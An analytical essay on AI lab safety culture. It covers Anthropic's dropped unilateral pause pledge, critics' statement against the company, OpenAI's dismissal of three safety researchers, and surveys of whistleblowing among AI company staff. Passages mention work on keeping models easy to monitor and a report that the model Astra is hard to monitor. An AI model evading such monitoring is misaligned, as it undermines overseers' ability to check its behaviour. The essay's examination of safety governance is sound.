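Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause AI development unilaterally is a harder test of whether staff identity shapes safety decisions, because keeping that promise could have seriously harmed the company. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors and does little to reduce the overall risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns that this reasoning leads to a vicious cycle in which looser commitments let companies develop AI faster, and faster competition gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

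If one cautious company pauses for six months and its three rivals don't, the most advanced AI may end up in less careful hands. If all four companies reason this way, none will pause, even if each would prefer that everyone did. Stronger convictions among staff wouldn't solve this problem, since employees who sincerely care about safety could oppose a unilateral pause because they want the careful company to stay ahead. This helps explain how Amodei and so many employees could sign a letter asking the government to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

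On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, signed the statement and called the signatories a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

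The coalition is unusual in including both Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears that advanced AI will kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. People with such different aims can't share a standard for what would make a company safe, so their agreement is better evidence of Anthropic's image than of its practices. Another signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which four months earlier had ranked Anthropic first. These positions can be consistent, since a company can be the best in its industry and still deserve only a C+.

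Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after Coxon accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The claim about safeguards compares Anthropic with its competitors, but Coxon's complaint was that none of them were safe enough. The policy is also a weaker defense than it would have been in January, before the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

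Engineers who see themselves as guarding against one kind of danger can also pay less attention to others. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic's policies have focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. An engineer who shares the company's view of safety may work hard on a test for bioweapons but regard a misleading answer about medication as the product team's problem.

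### Does feeling good make people careless?

The psychological theory of moral licensing would explain why a safety-minded company might tolerate gaps. According to the theory, people who have done something good, or been reminded that they are good, feel freer to behave badly afterward. An engineer who spent the morning on alignment research might then skip a scan in the afternoon without feeling guilty.

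The evidence for moral licensing, the idea that doing good makes people feel freer to behave worse afterward, is shaky. In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But Blanken's team had earlier tried three times to repeat a well-known result, in which writing about one's own good qualities made people less generous, and failed each time. Kuper and Bott later reanalyzed the published studies to correct for journals' preference for positive results. One method left a small effect and another left essentially none. Most of the experiments also involved students or online volunteers making a minor choice a few minutes later, so the results may not apply to engineers making decisions at a company over several years.

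A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve guilt or moral credit, is that people check less carefully when they trust their colleagues to be careful. Suppose two reviewers each independently catch 80% of serious problems. Together they miss only 4% (20% of 20%). If each relaxes because they know the other is conscientious, and now catches only 50%, together they miss 25%. This can happen even though both reviewers still care about safety and a second person always checks.

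Familiarity may have the same effect. People who handle a dangerous system every day without an accident learn from experience that small lapses don't matter, whatever they learned in training. Anthropic was slow to notice that its bioweapon filters were off. There is no evidence that its staff's view of themselves as safe caused the delay, but the lapse shows that a company with safety-minded staff still needs to check that its filters are on.

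### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't give details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

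The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

| Researcher | Reason or activity in dispute | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
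| Wang | Says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They deny leaking information to the press about how hard Astra is to monitor.

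Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets or invading someone's privacy. The researchers know what they did, but have an obvious interest in describing it favorably and may not know everything the investigation found. Perhaps they did break a rule, but OpenAI would have been more forgiving of people in less sensitive jobs.

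The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If staff don't know what the three did wrong, they can't tell how to avoid it, so the safest choice is to say less to outsiders. An engineer might stop sending METR an unflattering log even if OpenAI would have been happy to share it.

The researchers' claim about their colleagues is secondhand, and people who have just lost their jobs may hear mostly from those who sympathize. Some outside scrutiny continued, as METR published its critical review of OpenAI's internal monitoring later in October, although the testing was probably well under way before the dismissals. OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

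According to the researchers, Wang had also coined the term "pacing," which the July letter made popular. OpenAI had endorsed that letter, and 394 of its employees had signed it. Nothing connects the letter to the dismissal. But the case illustrates how handling sensitive evidence with an outside investigator can end in a dispute about one person's conduct, whereas asking the government for help alongside hundreds of colleagues carries little risk.

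OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three cases. The letter asks it to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. If the rule specified, for example, which logs METR could see and who had to approve access to any others, engineers could follow it without guessing how senior managers would react.

### What surveys of insiders can show

AIWI has surveyed employees of leading AI companies. Nathan Labenz, who supports the group, summarized the results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from before the 2026 incidents. Most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. None were confident that regulators would understand their concerns and act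 effectively on them, and more than 90% couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers.

Labenz's summary doesn't give the number of respondents or a response rate, so these percentages are only a rough guide. A result of exactly 0% or 100% often means that few people answered. If 20 randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence in regulators, as many as 14% of the workforce could still have confidence in them. The respondents also probably weren't a random sample, because worried employees have more reason to answer a whistleblowing group's questions.

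The group has since designed a new anonymous survey with Coventry University. On its website, AIWI invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take part, and asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for. This should encourage candor, but an open invitation has no meaningful response rate, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. The survey therefore won't show whether people speak up more at a company with a stronger safety identity. (AIWI also promises to collect no metadata while saying that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might put off the most nervous employees.)

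*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), a University of Manchester announcement, describes a study in which Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers recognized ethical risks easily and could describe safeguards they wanted, but they lacked the authority or support to introduce them, and said that raising concerns was bad for their careers. Widder and colleagues found something similar. The announcement doesn't give the number of engineers interviewed, and they weren't specifically from the companies that build the most advanced models.

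### Career risk and unreported findings

Perceived career risk can stop a safety tool from working even if the tool runs perfectly. Suppose an engineer sees a worrying result and reports it when

p × b > r × c

where p is the probability that the problem is real, b is how much the engineer values preventing it, r is the perceived chance of punishment for reporting it, and c is how bad the punishment would be. Let b be 10 and c be 20. If the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance of punishment, r × c is 1, and they will report anything more than 10% likely to be real. If a colleague's dismissal raises the perceived risk to 25%, r × c is 5, and they will report only what is more than 50% likely to be real.

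The monitor works just as well as before, and its usage records look the same, but the company no longer hears about problems that seem between 10% and 50% likely to be real. Those may be the most useful to hear about early, because few problems look certain at first. The many insiders who doubt their own judgment would be the first to stop reporting problems.

Conviction can offset some of this. If the engineer cares twice as much about the harm, b is 20 and the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. But a committed employee may also have more to lose. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was "much more than a job" and that its mission had been central to their lives. If losing that job would also be twice as bad, c is 40 and the threshold returns to 50%. Loyalty could even raise the threshold above that of someone who saw the company as an ordinary employer, particularly if the loyal employee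 believed that bad publicity would help a less careful competitor.

Money can reinforce loyalty. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research in which people were more willing to be dishonest as a group when the whole group would share the reward. It suggests that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Employees may also worry that a written concern will help somebody sue the company, or that talking to an outside reviewer will break a confidentiality agreement.

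This last fear has a precedent at OpenAI. In May 2024, news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, or lose shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. The Information reports that another, unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its request to publish whistleblowing policies.

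The compliance paper recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what employees may tell reviewers. Anonymity is hard to protect when only four people saw an alert. Who receives the report also matters. Transformer points out that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. According to Koch, more than 70% of people who take a concern to the US financial regulator have already raised it inside their company, so a bad internal channel can waste the best chance to fix a problem quietly.

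### Who can stop the work

Employees who raise safety concerns still need someone with the power to act on them. OpenAI recently put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, is leaving, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The new structure could give safety staff more influence, because they would hear about new models earlier and their leader could change research plans directly. It could also weaken their influence if the person who decides whether to delay a project is responsible for finishing it on time.

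A company whose staff all rate safety highly can still neglect it if they rate ten other things just as highly. Careful work is slow and irritating, and each week the reason to hurry is more specific than the reason not to. Engineers who think the rules are just for show will look for ways around them, and those who disagree with a pause can leave for a less cautious company. Managers find it hard to stop a project when a hundred people are waiting for instructions and wondering whether they will lose their jobs.

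Some of this has little to do with staff identity. A company could decide in advance what its researchers would work on during a pause and tell them that their jobs were safe. It could also give any engineer the right to halt a run, as some industries do with dangerous physical work, and publicly thank those who use it, even for false alarms. If nobody used that right during a year of ambiguous alerts, the company would have good reason to ask whether staff believed they were allowed to.
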